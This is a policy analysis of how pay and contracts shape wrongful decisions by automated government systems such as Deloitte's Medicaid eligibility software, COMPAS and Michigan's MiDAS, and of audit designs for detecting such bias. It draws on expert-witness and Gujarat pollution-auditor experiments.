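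ICE's policy is a simpler explanation for the rise in ankle monitors since June 2025 than any change in the score. If officers have orders to use the devices whenever possible, they don't need a high score to justify one. The score may still influence who gets a monitor first, because most people in the programme didn't have one by mid-2026.

A government can also distort a risk tool without a firm's help. Since 2012, ICE has used a separate system to recommend whom to detain. Evans and Koulish, the first researchers to obtain its algorithm, concluded that political preferences drove its recommendations more than actual risk. *The human factor*, a study of 1.4 million of its assessments from 2012 to 2016, describes how policy preferences changed which violations counted and how much.

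An auditor could test BI's influence by checking a random sample of the violations in its database against phone logs, photos and messages from the time. If the mistakes mostly made people look less compliant, the auditor could then recalculate their scores with the correct entries and count how many had received stricter supervision than similar people with accurate files. Congress may soon be able to request those records. Scripps News' *ICE contractors see green even as blue wave hits Washington* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bennie Thompson, the incoming chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, demanded that DHS preserve all its records and contracts.

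## Systems whose makers are paid whatever the outcome: Deloitte, COMPAS and Michigan's MiDAS

Concentrix ended up earning 11% of the savings it made on tax credits, and the WISeR firms earn 25% of the estimated savings from care they refuse. If fees like these explain wrongful decisions, systems whose makers earn no such fee should make fewer of them, or at least err in both directions. Three American systems allow a rough comparison. Deloitte builds software that determines who gets Medicaid, Northpointe sold courts the COMPAS risk score, and Michigan used MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. The Medicaid and unemployment systems made serious errors, mostly against the people they assessed.

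### How Texans lost Medicaid over paperwork

People on Medicaid have to renew their coverage at least once a year. Texas handles renewals through TIERS, a system that Deloitte maintains. TIERS first checks a person's income and circumstances against data the government already holds. If it can confirm them, it renews coverage automatically. Otherwise, the state mails the person a form and a list of required documents. If the state doesn't receive the form within 30 days, TIERS can end the coverage without any action from a caseworker.

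With this design, a technical failure at almost any step can end someone's coverage, whatever the contractor earns. In January 2024 three advocacy groups, the National Health Law Program, EPIC and Upturn, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to investigate. According to their *Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024), Texas renewed only 2.9% of people from existing data, against a national average of 32%. The rest had to deal with forms. Some who sent their documents lost coverage because TIERS did not register the documents, and the online portal indicated to others that they had nothing to send.

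TIERS also misapplied some eligibility rules. Newborns on Medicaid are entitled to 12 months of coverage, but state workers warned in 2023 that a glitch was about to cut off hundreds or thousands of them. The workers estimated that more than 5,800 pregnant women had lost coverage too early. They also wrote that about 68,000 people had wrongly lost coverage in May and did not get it back until 5 August.

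The groups' legal arguments are that the false deadlines and notices were deceptive, and that Deloitte unfairly let faults recur in Texas after seeing them in other states. Its Tennessee system, for example, had failed to cover newborns properly in 2019. They argue that Deloitte could have tested all its systems for a fault found in one, at a reasonable cost.

These are allegations, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The complaint lists 13 Deloitte states that wrongly renewed whole households together instead of checking each person. But federal regulators found the same fault in 29 states and Washington, D.C., so more than half of those places were not on the complaint's list. The 2.9% may also partly reflect Texas's own choices about which data to accept. Kenneth Smith, who leads Deloitte's human services division, told KFF Health News that the allegations were "without merit".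 The FTC confirmed that it had received the complaint but would not comment beyond that.

### What the Tennessee court found

The evidence from Tennessee is much stronger because it went through a trial. Deloitte built the state's eligibility system, TEDS, which launched in 2019. People who had lost coverage sued the director of TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, but not Deloitte. In August 2024 the judge decided ten of the fifteen disputed issues at least partly in the plaintiffs' favour.

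One group of errors affected disabled people who had once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for people with very little money. Several categories of Medicaid protect them after SSI stops, each with its own way of counting income. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee describes how TEDS failed for months to consistently load the data that identified these people.

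Michael Hill qualified as a disabled adult child, a category that excludes a person's Social Security income. TEDS instead put him in a category that excludes only certain cost-of-living increases. Suppose someone in his position receives $1,200 a month, $200 of it from those increases, and the limit is $800. He qualifies under the correct category because none of that income counts, but the wrong category counts $1,000 and puts him over the limit. Hill's sister appealed in May 2019, and his lawyers told TennCare the correct category ten days later. TennCare still stopped his coverage while the appeal was pending, restored it when the lawyers complained, and didn't put him in the right category until April 2020.

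Another error began when the state moved its old records into TEDS. DiJuana Davis's family shared a case number with another family, so the conversion merged the two. TennCare then wrote to the wrong address, got no answer and ended coverage for Davis and her five children. She lost a planned operation to prevent pregnancy. KFF Health News reports that she became pregnant before she could rebook it and developed a dangerous complication. TennCare couldn't tell which other families it had merged and relied on them to appeal or apply again.

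The judge also found serious faults that had little to do with Deloitte's code. TennCare closed appeals it thought raised no "valid factual dispute", which denied people hearings they were entitled to. Its letters didn't mention that anyone who sent missing documents within 90 days could have their coverage restored retroactively. More than 179,000 people received a letter that cited a 95-page set of regulations instead of the rule that disqualified them. Kimberly Hagan, TennCare's director of member services, admitted that the law required a specific citation, but said other system changes had been more urgent.

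Hagan also had the final say over the design of TEDS and still approves its updates. That supports Deloitte's usual reply that the states own these systems and make the decisions. It doesn't clear the company, which designed and built the software, but it makes the errors hard to attribute to a contractor's greed. Tennessee pays about a third of its Medicaid costs and the federal government pays the rest, so the two governments kept whatever was saved when eligible people went without care, and Deloitte earned nothing from it.

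Judge Crenshaw (2024) clarified in September that his ruling was not yet a final judgment. The time to appeal would start only after mediation had ended and he had issued one.

### When a repair is also a sale

Deloitte has a financial interest in how faults get fixed. It says it repairs defects without charge, while states pay for changes, but in practice the two are hard to tell apart, and Deloitte earns more if a problem counts as a change.

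KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* describes several such disputes. Beverly Likens lost her coverage in Kentucky in June 2023, partly because an error blocked her new online application. A lawyer quickly got it restored, but the state took ten months to make the first part of the repair. The full change request cost $522,455 for more than 3,500 hours of work, or just under $150 an hour. Kentucky said the request addressed a limitation of the system and not a technical fault, a distinction that determined whether Deloitte could charge for the work.

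In Florida, advocates sued over letters that didn't explain why people were losing Medicaid. The state asked Deloitte what it would take to change the letters, and the company estimated about 28,000 hours, more than twice the 12,600 that Florida sets aside each year for all revisions. A Deloitte manager agreed in court that extra hours meant more revenue. Deloitte later offered a narrower version that would take 12,000 hours. The company doesn't always charge when it could. The manager also testified that it had fixed a problem with coverage for new mothers for free, although he did not think the problem was a defect.

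Tennessee raised its cap on payments to Deloitte for change orders from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years. The state said it would never pay for a vendor's mistakes, and attributed the increase to modernisation and new federal requirements. Those reasons may well account for most of the money. It is also hard to tell from a spending cap how much of the work was repair.

A contractor that is paid to change its system after launch has less reason to catch faults beforehand. After the troubled 2016 launch of its system in Rhode Island, Deloitte acknowledged that a pilot would have been a very good idea. But the incentive doesn't favour denying benefits, because a fault that gives Medicaid to ineligible people can bring in as much repair work as one that takes it from eligible people.

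Deloitte's systems may well make both kinds of mistake, ending coverage wrongly and continuing it wrongly. People who keep coverage they shouldn't have rarely sue, so lawsuits and news reports would show mostly wrongful terminations even if the errors were evenly balanced. A more convincing reason to expect a real imbalance is the default rule that a person loses coverage when a document goes missing. Concentrix's claimants lost tax credits in much the same way, so at least some of that harm would probably have happened without a commission.

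### Why states stay

A customer who could easily leave would have more power to demand early repairs. In Michigan, a 2010 state audit found that Deloitte had not passed on the knowledge and skills the state needed to run its system alone. The original contract grew from about $70 million to $124.1 million, according to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. Michigan says it can now run the system independently, but its latest contract with Deloitte, worth $197.4 million, lasts until 2030.

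Changing suppliers is also risky. Before it hired Deloitte, Tennessee had cancelled a contract with Northrop Grumman because of long delays. A state that changes suppliers also has to move its records again, and the Davis family lost its coverage because of such a move.

Colorado tried to put pressure on Deloitte without ending its contract. After a 2020 audit found errors in 67% of the letters to enrollees it sampled, the state renegotiated the contract, increased its oversight and obtained a $5 million credit towards further work. A 2023 audit found problems in 90% of the letters it sampled. The auditors may have counted different things, and Colorado says it has since rewritten most of the letters, but the credit evidently didn't get them fixed quickly.

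Deloitte says its repairs are slow because each state's system is custom-built, and that the company often isn't the cause of the delay. Both points are plausible. Texas had 45 temporary workarounds in use in 2023, one of them nearly 14 years old, and the state decided which fixes came first. But Deloitte built Tennessee's system from parts of Georgia's, and it told Michigan that the state benefited from its expertise "drawn from across the nation". It's fair to expect that expertise to include some knowledge of faults already found in other states.

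### New work rules, same systems

New Medicaid rules will make these systems' work much harder. From 2027, 42 states and Washington, D.C., must require many adults on Medicaid to prove that they do 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, unless they are exempt. From the end of 2026, states must also check the eligibility of millions of adults twice a year instead of once. If a fault wrongly removed 1% of eligible people at each check, a second check would nearly double the number removed each year, even if the software got no worse.

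The software has to identify disabled people because they are among those who should be exempt. Marie Noon, a Michigan woman with a rare form of arthritis, applied in August 2025 for a programme for disabled people who work. The state told her that she wasn't disabled and earned too much, and didn't reverse the decision until January 2026. Her lawyer said the state already had records proving her disability. Deloitte, which says it has found no fault that routinely causes such denials, declined to answer detailed questions about Noon.

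States are paying for the changes. KFF Health News reports that Deloitte estimated two Medicaid updates in Wisconsin would cost nearly $6 million, and that its work in Illinois includes a fixed fee of $2 million for the work requirements. A fixed fee at least removes the reward for extra hours. In January, federal officials said that ten contractors, including Deloitte, would offer states help at low or no cost, according to Healthcare Dive. It's unclear what Deloitte has discounted. Vermont found that another contractor's offer applied only to a product the state couldn't use.

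Wisconsin expects about 63,000 adults to lose coverage under the work rules, which would save $532.6 million in a year. That is nearly 90 times the price of Deloitte's two updates. The governments that pay for Medicaid therefore have most of the financial interest in removing people from it. The large saving gives officials little financial reason to fix the system quickly, though it doesn't make the removals wrongful.

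### COMPAS and the value of a secret

COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now called Equivant, sold it to courts and prison services. The company had a commercial interest in winning contracts and keeping competitors from copying the product, but no stake in whether a particular defendant scored high or low.

The COMPAS score runs from 1 to 10 and ranks a defendant against a reference group. Doubling every weight in the formula would leave the ranking unchanged, so nobody's score would change. Scores from 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. To make the results harsher, the company would have to change the reference group, the balance between the weights, or the labels.

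The company that sold COMPAS had no obvious reason to skew its risk scores. Fear of bad publicity might push a seller slightly towards higher scores, because a killing by someone rated low-risk would be widely reported, while nobody can identify the people rated high-risk who would have stayed out of trouble. But many courts buy risk scores to jail fewer people, which gives sellers a reason to keep scores low. There is no good evidence that either pressure affected COMPAS.

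Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis challenged the secrecy of the scoring method, arguing that he couldn't contest a score without knowing how the company had calculated it.

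In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and not as the deciding factor. It also required reports to judges to warn, among other things, that the formula was secret, that the scores described groups rather than individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about racial bias.

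The limits are hard to apply. The court still allowed judges to use the score when considering whether a person could safely serve a sentence in the community, and a judge who decides that the person can't will usually send them to prison. A warning that the weights are secret also doesn't help a judge decide how much to discount the score.

Checking the inputs isn't enough either. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after the parole board turned him down. He couldn't show whether the mistake had affected his score because he didn't know how COMPAS weighted the answers.

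Outsiders can still test COMPAS's results. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked them against later arrests. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups' rearrest rates differ.

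That analysis could measure the pattern of errors but not its cause. To test whether commercial pressure had distorted the scores, a researcher would need to know when the company changed the formula, the reference group or the cut-offs, and for which customers. Without that information, if scores rose after a contract renewal, nobody outside the company could tell a deliberate change to the scoring from a change in the people being scored.

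The secrecy has commercial value. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only a person's age and number of past convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Each was right roughly two-thirds of the time. A county that knew this might not pay for a licence. COMPAS does not support the claim that fees cause harsh decisions, but it shows how a seller's secrecy can make that claim very hard to test, even when the seller has no stake in the individual result.

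### MiDAS and Michigan's fourfold penalty

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants and employers had reported. If the figures didn't match, it could send the claimant a questionnaire, determine that they had committed fraud and demand the money back. According to Gilman, it accused over 40,000 people of fraud in less than two years with no human involvement. She describes incomplete data, inaccurate calculations, and notices worded so that people inadvertently admitted to fraud.

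According to claimants who sued, one of MiDAS's calculations took the wages employers reported for each quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and correctly claims $300 a week for the remaining seven. Spread over 13 weeks, her $6,000 becomes about $462 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in every week she claimed. Claimants who didn't answer the questionnaire within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, and some never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they no longer used.

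If the agency wrongly demanded back her whole $2,100, the 400% penalty would add $8,400, for a total of $10,500. More than a thousand people accused by MiDAS declared bankruptcy.

The state later reviewed its own findings. The widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from its first batch of 22,427 automated cases. The full review gave a lower but still terrible figure:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Findings that were wrong |
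|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These rates cover all the findings reviewed, not only those people had challenged, so they are much better evidence than the overturn rates for Concentrix or naviHealth. They measure wrongful findings of fraud, and some of the people wrongly accused had been overpaid through an honest mistake and still owed the original sum. The staff in the second row got nearly half of their cases wrong. Their lower rate doesn't prove that they halved the errors, because they may have received different cases.

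The penalties went to a fund that the agency could use for its running costs, and income from them reportedly rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. Concentrix earned at most 11p for each pound it saved, while Michigan could charge four dollars in penalties for each dollar it claimed back. If money encouraged anyone to leave MiDAS uncorrected, it was most likely the state. But officials may have taken the rise in income as a sign that the new system was catching more fraud, so it doesn't show that they wanted false accusations.

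Michigan bought parts of MiDAS from outside firms, including FAST Enterprises and SAS. The state has a known financial interest in penalties. Ruling out a similar interest for the firms would require checking their contracts for bonuses or savings targets, so MiDAS is a less certain comparison than Deloitte or COMPAS.

In 2015 the agency stopped letting software alone issue fraud findings. After a federal settlement in 2017, it reviewed its past findings and refunded about $21 million. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could also seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and that October the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

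## How distortion is detected and told apart from ordinary error

Michigan could calculate an error rate for MiDAS because it reviewed its fraud findings, including those that nobody had challenged. Most agencies know only how many people appealed and how many won, which can be very misleading.

Suppose a firm denies 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly denied, 20 appeal, as do 8 people whose claims were rightly denied, and 18 of the 28 appeals succeed. Appeals therefore overturn 64% of the challenged denials, or 1.8% of all denials, while the true error rate is 20%. The firm's critics can accurately quote the 64% figure while the firm accurately quotes the 1.8% figure.

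A second invented firm has exactly the same record on appeal but makes far fewer mistakes:

| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful denials | 200 | 40 |
| Appeals against wrongful denials | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 8 | 8 |
| Successful appeals | 18 | 18 |
| Overturn rate, as a share of challenged denials | 64% | 64% |
| Overturn rate, as a share of all denials | 1.8% | 1.8% |
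| True error rate | 20% | 4% |

At the second firm, half of the people who are wrongly denied file an appeal, compared with a tenth at the first. An agency would need those proportions to estimate the number of wrongful denials from the number of appeals, but it can't calculate them without already knowing which denials were wrongful.

The number of appeals also depends on how easy it is to appeal. If the first firm wrote clearer letters, 100 of the 200 people might appeal and 90 might win. Reversals would then rise from 1.8% to at least 9% of all denials, even though the firm had made no more mistakes. A contract that punishes only reversals therefore gives the firm a reason to keep its letters confusing.

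### Deciding a sample again

An agency can measure wrongful denials directly by having some cases decided again. In a blind re-decision, someone who doesn't know the first result and gains from neither outcome decides the same file under the same rules. The agency should pick the files at random from all the firm's decisions. It should also hide the software's score, because a reviewer who sees a score of 92% may go along with it.

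The sample can be fairly small. If reviewers find that 20% of *n* denials were wrongful, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / *n*),

which comes to 3.9 percentage points for 400 files. The true rate is then probably between 16% and 24%, whether the firm made 10,000 denials or a million. Halving the margin takes four times as many files.

Reviewers' own mistakes can make a firm's error rate look higher than it is. Suppose 5% of a firm's denials are wrongful and reviewers misjudge 10% of all files. Out of every 1,000 denials, they will catch 45 of the 50 wrongful ones but also object to 95 of the 950 correct ones, so the firm's error rate will look like 14%. To correct for this, the agency needs to know how often neutral reviewers disagree, which it can measure by giving some files to two of them. Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini (2013), in *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*,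 describe an example from Hawaii, where the court appoints three mental health evaluators, one from the state health department and two independent. Neither the prosecution nor the defence picks them, so their disagreements are unlikely to come from loyalty to one side and give a baseline for ordinary error.

Neutral reviewers can also help when experts already disagree. In American cases about whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences, researchers had found that the state's experts gave the same offenders much higher psychopathy scores than the defence's experts did. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues had two independent raters rescore the files of 44 of those offenders, along with 44 whom only the state's expert had scored. The two raters agreed with each other, which makes it less likely that the opposing experts differed merely because the scoring was vague.

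A reviewer who sees only the file can't catch a mistake in it. If a claimant's tenancy agreement was still in Concentrix's unopened post, a blind reviewer would have stopped her award just as the firm did. The agency therefore has to contact the person or check the original records for part of the sample. Even then, it will know only how many denials were wrongful, not what caused them.

### Which way the errors fall

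To find out whether errors favour the firm, the agency has to re-decide approvals as well as denials. Suppose a random sample of all decisions contains 60 errors, of which 42 favour the firm. If errors were equally likely to go either way, 42 or more would favour the firm less than one time in 500, so chance would be a poor explanation.

But an even split is seldom the right comparison, because a rule that ends someone's coverage when a document goes missing will produce mostly wrongful denials, whoever applies it. Suppose that 65% of the errors salaried staff make in the same work are also against the person. At that rate, an average of 39 of the 60 errors would be against the person, and chance alone would produce 42 or more about one time in four. The 42 errors would still show that the system is harder on eligible people than on ineligible ones, but they would be very weak evidence that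 the fee had influenced its decisions.

If a firm earns a percentage of the value of the claims it denies, another test is whether the wrongful share of its denials rises with the value of the claim. The firm earns ten times as much from wrongly denying a $5,000 claim as from wrongly denying a $500 one, while an ordinary error such as lost post should affect both about equally. Larger claims may also be harder to judge, so the test needs a comparison with salaried staff. If the wrongful share rises for the firm but not for salaried staff, the fee becomes a more plausible cause.

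### The same files under different pay

Differences in caseload make most comparisons between firms unreliable, including those between the WISeR states. An agency can remove these differences by giving the same files to the firm's reviewers and to salaried ones. The firm's staff shouldn't know which files are tests, or they may take more care than usual. If they deny 30% of the files and the salaried staff deny 22%, something about the firm accounts for the extra eight points. It could be the fee, the training, the software or the time allowed for each file. To isolate the effect of the fee, the agency would have to vary it within one firm, for example by paying commission on some randomly chosen batches and a flat rate on others.

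Selection is another problem, because agencies don't award contracts at random. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, describes this problem with expert witnesses. When experts tend to agree with the side that hired them, being hired may have changed their opinions, but lawyers may also have picked experts who already agreed with them, or experts may have chosen to work for the side they already favored.

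Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who worked in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death penalty cases only for the defence, and none would take them only for the prosecution. On average, those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the psychologists who would work for either side. Similarly, an agency keen to save money may choose a firm whose software was already strict before anyone discussed a fee.

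### Experts who thought they were on a side

Daniel Murrie and three colleagues dealt with both problems in a 2013 experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing offenders if they agreed to come back and score case files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states took the training, and 108 returned three weeks later and were paid $100 per file.

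A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes. He told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the others that he worked for the defence. A 2013 account, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them*, reports that he hinted to both groups at future work if the job went well. Everyone then scored the same three files of real sex offenders, and some also scored a fourth, of a man with very few psychopathic traits. The researchers discarded the results of four participants who guessed that it was an experiment.

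One of the tools was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits. Scoring it requires a good deal of judgement, for example about whether a person is "glib". On all three main files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average. A score of 30 or more usually counts as dangerous, so three points can matter a great deal to someone near that threshold.

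The researchers also paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary variation between scorers should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

The largest effect in the study was *d* = 0.85, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison scored higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. Not every expert's scoring was biased, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, and experience and specialty did not predict who was affected. When the researchers sent participants their results, people in public jobs thought private practitioners would be the vulnerable ones, and older experts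 thought younger ones would be. A reviewer's sincere belief that the fee doesn't affect her is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

The experiment is strong evidence that knowing who hired them changed some experts' scores, because the files were the same and the experts were randomly assigned to a side. It didn't test contingency fees, since everyone earned $100 a file whatever score they gave. The experts may have wanted more work, or they may just have felt part of a team. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it can't show which side moved away from the score an independent expert would have given.

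Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an allegation of child abuse was credible. Participants believed they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. Final ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the defence group put more weight on evidence against the allegation. Half the participants also used a structured method that sets each piece of evidence against every competing explanation, but it did not significantly reduce the bias. Participants received only a voucher worth a few euros, and more than half were still studying, so the side they worked for may have influenced them less than it would in a real case. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that a structured method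 will protect reviewers from the influence of a fee.

This effect may be weaker in software, since a fixed formula gives the same score for the same answers, whoever is paying. The experiment offers some support for using such a formula, because the effect was smaller on its second tool, the Static-99R, which an article from Palo Alto University describes as more structured and less dependent on judgement. The two groups' scores on the Static-99R differed significantly for only one of the four offenders.

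People still have to decide what a score means. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 evaluators and found that they reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differently depending on the side they usually worked for. Because this was a survey, it can't rule out that evaluators chose the side that suited their existing views. A software firm makes similar choices when it picks the reference group, the labels and the cut-off, and each choice affects everyone the system scores. In the experiment, the experts who stayed impartial partly offset those who didn't, but nothing similar offsets a biased setting in the software.

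### When the pay changes

When a firm's fee changes, reviewers can check whether its decisions change too. Suppose one region switches from commission to a flat fee, and blind re-decision shows the share of denials that are wrongful falling from 20% to 12%. In a second region, which keeps the commission, the share falls from 19% to 16%. Three of the first region's eight points of improvement probably reflect a change common to both regions, such as clearer forms. The change in pay would account for the other five, provided the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions.

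A sample of 400 files is enough to measure a single error rate but too small for this comparison. With 400 files from each region before the change and 400 after it, the five-point estimate has a margin of error of about seven points, so the true effect could be zero. Even 1,600 files in each group would leave a margin of nearly four points. An agency that reviews a few hundred files and finds no effect may have used too small a sample to detect one.

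The real cases in this report lack a clean comparison of this kind. Concentrix's caseload and support changed along with its fee, and neither Shi's study nor WISeR includes a firm paid a flat fee. An agency planning to change its contracts could create one by randomly choosing which regions switch first.

### Cases near the cut-off

Clear cases can hide a badly chosen cut-off. Suppose a firm makes 900 clear denials, 95% of them correct, and 100 borderline ones, 40% of them correct. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%, but its accuracy on the borderline denials is far below the 75% cut-off from the report's first invented example. Re-deciding the 100 denials closest to the cut-off would reveal the problem much faster than sampling from all 1,000.

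Scores near the cut-off can also reveal tampering. If staff nudge individual scores over the line, unusually many cases will sit just above it and unusually few just below. An auditor can spot this pattern without opening a case file. The pattern may also have an innocent cause, such as claimants limiting their hours to stay under an income limit. It doesn't appear if the firm moves the cut-off instead of changing scores.

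### Contracts, logs and court records

To detect a moved cut-off, the auditor needs a log of the settings. Software can be rerun under its old settings, unlike the experts in Murrie's study, who could not forget which side they were on and score the file again. If the firm has kept the old version, the auditor can run the same 10,000 cases under both settings and list everyone whose result changes. The auditor can then re-decide a sample from that list to estimate how many of the extra denials were wrongful. The contract therefore has to require the firm to keep its logs and old versions and to let the agency use them.

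Internal documents can help explain why someone changed a setting. CVS's concern that a model approved too many requests became public only because a Senate subcommittee obtained the company's records, and much of what the public knows about WISeR came from a lawsuit. Such records are the best evidence of motive, but they are a selective sample because plaintiffs and journalists look for the most damaging pages. A memo about savings also doesn't establish that anyone lost a benefit they were due. These documents are most useful when reviewers also re-decide cases from before and after the date in the memo.

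### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experiment on auditors' pay, which was run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times to measure emissions. Plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

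The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, plants had to accept a randomly chosen auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

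In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy while keeping average pay the same. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Unlike the repeat measurements, the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

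| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The average gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat measurements had been 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system reduced it by about 70%.

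In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself, the researchers found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The result therefore doesn't come from better auditors signing up for the new system.

Pollution also fell at plants under the new system. About six months after the last audit, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution. The difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the readings from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The researchers tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

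The study's main limitation is that it tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Auditors also became more accurate at a plant under the old system if one of their readings there had recently been checked, which is weak evidence that the checks had an effect by themselves. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people making the checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

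In Gujarat the auditors depended on the party they were judging, so they were too lenient. A firm paid a share of savings has the opposite incentive. The remedy should work against either bias, since it stops pay from depending on which answer the firm gives. How well the checks would work depends on the decision. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later, but no instrument can measure whether a patient needed another week in a nursing facility, and by then her condition will have changed. School-bus videos are much more like the pollution case, because the footage stays the same and the rule is short.

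Random assignment is easier with software in one respect, because a computer can send each incoming case to one of several firms with almost no extra work. But this requires more than one firm, and WISeR gives each state to a single company. A state with one Medicaid eligibility system also has no alternative for its cases. An agency with only one system could still choose at random who checks it.

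### Remedies in pay and audit design

The Gujarat results are stronger evidence for the whole package than for any single part. The parts probably depend on each other, because auditors paid a higher flat fee could go on inventing readings if nobody checked them, and even with checks, plants could look for a lenient auditor if auditors were not assigned at random. The experts in Murrie's experiment also earned a flat fee and still leaned towards the side that had hired them, which is another reason not to rely on the fee alone. Whoever re-decides the sampled cases should therefore not know which firm made the original decision or what result the agency hopes for.

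Penalties based on a random sample also avoid the main weakness of clawbacks, which catch only the errors that people appeal. Return to the invented example in which a wrongful denial does $3,000 of harm and a missed ineligible claim costs $1,000. Suppose the agency pays a flat fee per file and re-decides a random share *s* of all files. It charges the firm 3*k* dollars for each wrongful denial it finds and *k* dollars for each wrongful approval. For a claim with a probability *p* of being ineligible, the firm expects to lose 3*ks*(1 − *p*) if it denies the claim and *ksp* if it approves it. Denying is the better choice for the firm when

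*ksp* > 3*ks*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* > 0.75.

That is the cut-off the public would choose, and it doesn't depend on *k*, *s* or the number of people who appeal. The agency only has to set the two penalties in proportion to the harm. The size of the penalties still matters, because tiny penalties give a firm little reason to investigate carefully before it estimates *p*. The calculation assumes that denying a claim costs the firm no more than approving it, and that reviewers catch both kinds of mistake equally often.

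The firm in the original example earned $100 for each denial, spent $20 on it and lost the fee if reviewers reversed it. Suppose the agency keeps those terms, re-decides a random 20% of denials and relies on those checks alone. If it also charges the firm a penalty *F* for each reversed denial, the firm breaks even at *p* = 0.75 when 80 = 0.20 × 0.25 × (100 + *F*). *F* therefore has to be $1,500, or 15 times the fee. Existing contracts contain much weaker versions of this arrangement, such as HMRC's monthly quality check on Concentrix and the quality score in WISeR.

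Few, if any, procurement or audit rules from 2025 or 2026 appear to require random assignment, central pay or independent back-checks for firms like these. In 2013, Duflo and her colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any audit market that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Much recent discussion concerns audits of AI companies, where the auditor again tends to depend on the company it examines. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) agrees that public appointment would reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it could cause delays and that private auditors might get less access to evidence than a public body would.

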